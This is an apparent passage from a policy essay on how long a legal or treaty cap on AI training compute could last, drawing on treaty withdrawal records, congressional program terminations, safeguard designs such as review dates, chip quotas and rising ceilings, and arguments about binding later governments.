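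The record for international organisations is similar. Good Authority's *good to know exiting an international organization* reports 488 exits between 1914 and 2022, with no rise in exits over the past 10 to 15 years. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that one departure does not usually destroy an organisation, although the risk grows with the share of members that leave.

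These figures make a compute treaty look safer than it would be. Helfer left out treaties between two countries, where withdrawals are much more common and one party's exit ends the agreement. A compute cap with fifty members would still depend on the United States and China, and neither would stay bound for long without the other. The United States has also withdrawn support from agreements or organisations more than 160 times since 1945, or about twice a year, according to the *ExitUS Dataset*.

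Nuclear arms control offers far fewer cases, but they are a closer match for limits on AI training compute. Since 1972, six agreements between Washington and Moscow that limited nuclear forces or missile defences have taken effect. None is still in force, because the United States withdrew from two, three expired, and New START replaced the sixth. But they lasted between five and 31 years, and four lasted at least 15, longer than most proposed AI pauses.

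A compute treaty with an end date would not be unusual. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos examined a random sample of agreements for *The Continent of International Law* (2016). More than 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones had a fixed term. The average agreement let members withdraw but had no escape clause to excuse them from its terms while they remained members. By that standard, MIRI's permanent treaty and a treaty with an escalator clause would both be unusual.

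The best evidence on domestic law comes from Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, who followed all 2,059 federal programmes created between 1971 and 2003. According to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, Congress cut, altered and ended programmes far more readily than scholars had assumed, and did so at a higher rate when control passed from one party to the other. Terminations jumped in Ronald Reagan's first year as president, for example.

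A cap that has to last ten years will probably face at least one change in control of the House. Control changed hands in 6 of the 17 elections from 1994 to 2026. At that rate, the chance of no change in the five elections held over ten years is about 11%. A new House majority can refuse to fund or renew a law, though it cannot repeal one alone.

Most federal programmes also pay somebody, which gives them defenders that a compute cap would lack. Those defenders do not always succeed. Scheffler (2024) describes how Congress and the courts removed or cut back several major parts of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, some before they had taken effect. He attributes this partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", choices that help a law pass but make it easier to undo. Feinstein's ten-year limit on the assault weapons ban was one such tradeoff.

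None of these studies estimates the probability that a compute cap would end. Treaties and spending programmes rarely restrict an activity worth tens of billions of dollars to a handful of companies, so a cap would probably be less durable than their averages suggest.

### Matching safeguards to routes

Most safeguards close one or two routes and leave the others as they were.

| Safeguard | Route it blocks | Route it leaves open |
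|---|---|---|
| Statute with express authority | Revocation by a president, and many court challenges | Repeal, loss of funding, non-enforcement |
| Review dates in place of expiry dates | Lapse through deadlock or neglect | Repeal, or a cap that goes out of date |
| A vote before the limit lifts | An official's finding that a condition is met | A legislature that has changed its mind |
| Audits ready beforehand | A period with no rules at all | The jump in compute |
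| Severable provisions with a fallback | Collapse of the whole law in court | Repeal |
| Longer notice | Sudden withdrawal from a treaty | Preparation during the notice period, or defiance |
| Limits on chip stocks | A large jump, however the cap ends | Better algorithms, or an end to the chip limits |

**Express authority.** The strongest legal basis for a cap is a statute that sets the FLOP figure, expressly lets an agency forbid training, and limits how far an official may change the figure. But Congress can disable a statute by restricting funding, without changing its text. In 1992 it barred the federal firearms agency from spending money on applications to restore gun rights, and for decades the agency could not process them even though the law still provided for them.

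An administration could also decline to enforce the cap, as the Commerce Department did with the Diffusion Rule. To guard against this, Congress could write the statute to let others sue a developer that exceeds the cap. A competitor that obeyed the cap and lost customers as a result would have the concrete injury that federal courts require. Competitors might also sue one another for commercial advantage, so the law would need to penalise weak claims.

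**Review dates.** A law can require a legislature to reconsider a limit but keep the limit in force if the legislature fails to act. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which its text gave the parties a choice between extending it indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. A compute statute could similarly require a vote on the FLOP figure every two years and keep the old figure if the vote failed. But Congress might ignore the review, leaving the cap in place while better algorithms made it less and less useful.

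**A vote to lift the limit.** Under an ordinary end condition, the official who finds that the condition has been met also ends the limit. Congress could instead have the agency report its finding and keep the cap in place until both chambers pass a resolution to lift it and the president signs it. One chamber could not lift the cap alone, because the Supreme Court ruled out one-chamber vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983. A department could then no longer end a pause by publishing a thin framework. But the cap might continue after everyone agreed that the condition was met, because some members wanted a concession on another subject.

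Treaties need a separate provision because presidents have withdrawn from them without asking Congress, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In December 2023 Congress barred presidents from withdrawing the United States from NATO without an act of Congress or the consent of two thirds of the Senate. It could pass a similar law for a compute treaty, although no court has decided whether such a law binds a president.

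**Audits in place before the cap ends.** Regulators could audit training runs below the cap from the day it takes effect, under a separate statute that would survive if a court struck the cap down. The auditors would then have years of practice by the time larger runs became legal. This would avoid the main fault in the 2017 gain-of-function decision, when the government replaced a pause with an untested review process.

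However, audits would not make the jump in compute any smaller. If the largest run grew 125-fold, auditors would have to judge a model far beyond any they had examined. A working audit system also gives officials a respectable reason to lift the cap early. They could say that audits are ready to replace it, though the audit procedures may be ready well before the science behind them.

**Severability clauses.** If a court finds one part of a law invalid, it must decide whether the rest can stand. In 2018 a federal judge in Texas held the entire Affordable Care Act invalid because Congress had reduced the penalty for going without insurance to zero. The act stayed in force during the appeals, and in 2021 the Supreme Court dismissed the case because the challengers had no right to bring it. Congress can use a severability clause to tell judges that it wants the other parts of a law to survive.

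A fallback rule states what takes effect if a court strikes down part of a law. Congress wrote one into its 1985 deficit law, which gave the head of its own audit office the final say over automatic spending cuts. The Supreme Court struck down that arrangement in 1986, and under the fallback the cuts needed a vote of Congress. Congress voted the same month as the ruling to reaffirm the cuts already made. A compute statute could provide that, if a court voids the ban, anyone planning a training run above the ban's compute threshold must notify the regulator 60 days before starting. This would raise fewer constitutional problems than a ban and would give Congress time to respond.

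**Longer notice.** Notice periods vary widely between treaties. Huikuri (2023) notes that a country can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time, but could leave the Paris climate agreement only after the agreement's first three years, and then only with a year's notice. Trump announced the American withdrawal from Paris in June 2017, but it took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election he lost, and his successor rejoined within months. When Trump withdrew again in 2025, the three-year bar had expired and the exit took only a year.

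A notice period also gives the other parties time to bargain. Helfer describes how the United States gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on airline liability, won the changes it wanted, and withdrew the notice before it took effect. Finke recommends a four-month notice period for an AI agreement, which would be shorter than most, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

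Companies in a country leaving a compute treaty could use a longer notice period to prepare, so the cap and inspections would have to stay in force until the last day. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a member leaves. A compute treaty could similarly keep a departing country's largest clusters open to inspection for some years after it leaves. A determined government can ignore these rules. North Korea suspended its 1993 notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty with one day left, and when it left in 2003, it claimed that it had to give only one more day's notice.

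**Limits on chip stocks.** *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide chip registry and production quotas alongside a FLOP ceiling. The paper treats its technical, tracking and legal controls as all necessary, but quotas would leave fewer chips available even after the legal controls had gone. If the world's chip stock keeps tripling each year, it will be 27 times as large in three years, compared with 3.4 times if quotas held growth to 1.5 times a year. A government can revoke a quota in a day, but companies would still need time to make the chips.

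Chip quotas are the only safeguard in the table that shrinks the jump in training compute whichever route ends the cap. Exit duties and inference-only chips extend the same idea. Quotas are also the most expensive safeguard, because the chips that would train frontier models also run products for millions of customers. Chipmakers, cloud companies and ordinary businesses would join the opposition to the cap, so quotas might make it more likely to end, as well as reducing the danger if it does.

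### A ceiling that rises

AI Impacts suggested a gradually rising ceiling but attached no numbers to the idea. Suppose the largest runs would grow fivefold a year without a cap, and that the law lets the ceiling grow threefold a year from the size of today's largest run. After three years, uncapped runs would be 5^3 = 125 times as large as at the start, while the ceiling would have reached 3^3 = 27. If the cap then ended and developers caught up completely, the jump would be

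(5/3)^3 ≈ 4.6.

Under a flat cap it would be 125. But the rising ceiling delays developers less. Without a cap, growing fivefold a year, they would have reached 27 times the starting size after about two years (5^2.05 ≈ 27). The rising ceiling makes them wait three years, a delay of about 11 months, whereas a flat cap delays them by the full three years.

| Yearly growth of the ceiling | Largest legal run after three years | Possible jump when the cap ends | Delay gained by then |
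|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 125 times | 3 years |
| 2 times | 8 | about 16 times | about 20 months |
| 3 times | 27 | about 4.6 times | about 11 months |
| 4 times | 64 | about 2 times | about 5 months |

The drop from 125 to 4.6 overstates the benefit of a rising ceiling. If developers under a flat cap recovered only half of the missed growth at once, their compute would jump about 11-fold. Developers under a rising ceiling would have done a larger training run every year, so they could probably close nearly all of their remaining gap at once. A fairer comparison may be 11 against 4.6, which is still a substantial reduction.

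A rising ceiling should also be easier to defend. Each developer knows when its next larger training run becomes legal, and it gains less by breaking the schedule than by ending a flat cap. If only the United States had a limit, a rising ceiling would also preserve its lead over China for longer than a flat cap would. On the earlier estimate, the largest Chinese runs would reach a flat American cap in about 21 months but would take almost five and a half years to reach a ceiling that tripled annually.

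The schedule depends on a forecast of compute growth, though. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite growth of 1.5 billion times in 14 years, or about 4.5 times a year. If growth slowed to 3.6 times a year, as it might once developers stop lengthening their training runs, a ceiling that tripled each year would delay developers by only about five months over three years. If growth fell below three times a year, the ceiling would not restrict anybody. The effect also depends on where the ceiling starts. A ceiling that began at 10^25 FLOP and tripled each year would take more than four years to reach the 10^27 FLOP used for today's leading models, and ending it after three years would allow a jump of about 460 times.

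Better algorithms complicate the choice. If they triple the effective compute from each FLOP every year, a ceiling that also triples lets effective compute grow ninefold a year, against 15-fold with no cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts revise the threshold whenever developers reach a known level of performance with less compute. To hold effective compute steady, regulators would have to cut the ceiling by two thirds every year. After three years, the largest possible run would have grown 125-fold and the ceiling would have fallen 27-fold, so the largest possible run would be 3,375 times the legal limit. A cap that does more to hold back capabilities therefore leaves a more dangerous overhang.

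### The case for easy reversal

A legislature that made a mistake should be able to correct it. NIH's first DNA guidelines were too strict, and it had no procedure for changing them. In a worse case, Congress in 1974 denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. The US government found Russia in full compliance in 1994, but Congress kept the restriction until 2012 and then replaced it with sanctions over human rights. A compute cap could also outlast its purpose, and it might do far more harm.

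Binding later governments also raises a democratic objection. Voters who elect a new Congress expect it to be able to change policy, particularly on a technology the old Congress may have understood poorly. In *Fletcher v. Peck* in 1810, the Supreme Court accepted the principle that "one legislature cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature".

A rule that is hard to end is also harder to adopt. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) found in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* that agreements in their sample without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with one. Helfer argues that an exit clause brings in more members and may persuade them to accept deeper commitments, because each can leave if the treaty turns out badly. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes such clauses as insurance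 for states deciding whether to join. Delay matters in AI because, if the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they more than double in size during another six months of bargaining.

In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), Koremenos argues that a fixed term can make a promise more believable. Her example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas. Brazil wanted to lock in its large share, while African producers expected to grow. Neither side would have accepted permanent quotas, but both could keep to temporary ones. They renegotiated the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%. Koremenos counts the series of agreements as one durable effort.

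The end of the coffee quotas is less encouraging. In 1989 the members failed to agree on new shares and suspended the quotas. Exporters sold stocks they had been holding back, and world prices fell by almost half within months. Koremenos thinks the agreement had served its purpose by then, but many growers lost much of their income. A compute cap renewed for short terms could likewise work for decades, then end abruptly when one negotiation fails and the held-back stock reaches the market all at once.

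The objection about binding later governments is weaker against most of the safeguards in the table. The next Congress can repeal a statute with no end date by the ordinary procedure, and a review date prompts it to consider repeal. The principle in *Fletcher* protects a legislature's power to act, but it does not require a law to expire when the legislature does nothing. Even constitutional entrenchment can fail. National prohibition of alcohol was part of the Constitution, and opponents still won two thirds of each chamber and three quarters of the states to end it in under 14 years.

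Supporters of a durable cap can also point out that lifting it too early is harder to undo than keeping it too long. A legislature can lift a cap later, but nobody can make developers forget how to train a dangerous model. AI Impacts adds that some policies may have to last a long time to do any good and could be very harmful if a government repealed them early. But keeping a cap too long can also do permanent harm, through deaths that better AI might have prevented or a lead lost to a rival. Which mistake is worse depends on how dangerous the next models are, the same question that first divided people over the cap.

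Much of the disagreement would ease if a cap were easy to correct but hard to abolish. The statute could let an official raise or lower the cap by up to, say, a factor of three in any year, with published reasons, and leave larger changes to Congress. An official could then fix an error like the one in the DNA case within months. But a president who wanted to get rid of the cap could have it raised every year, so the law would also need to limit the total change.

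The democratic objection is strongest against limits on chip stocks. A new government can repeal a statute in weeks, but if its predecessor has retired the country's training chips, it may have to wait years before the repeal has any effect. Supporters reply that allowing a dangerous model also constrains every later government. That is a good answer if the danger is real and near, but otherwise voters will have lost several years of a policy they chose.
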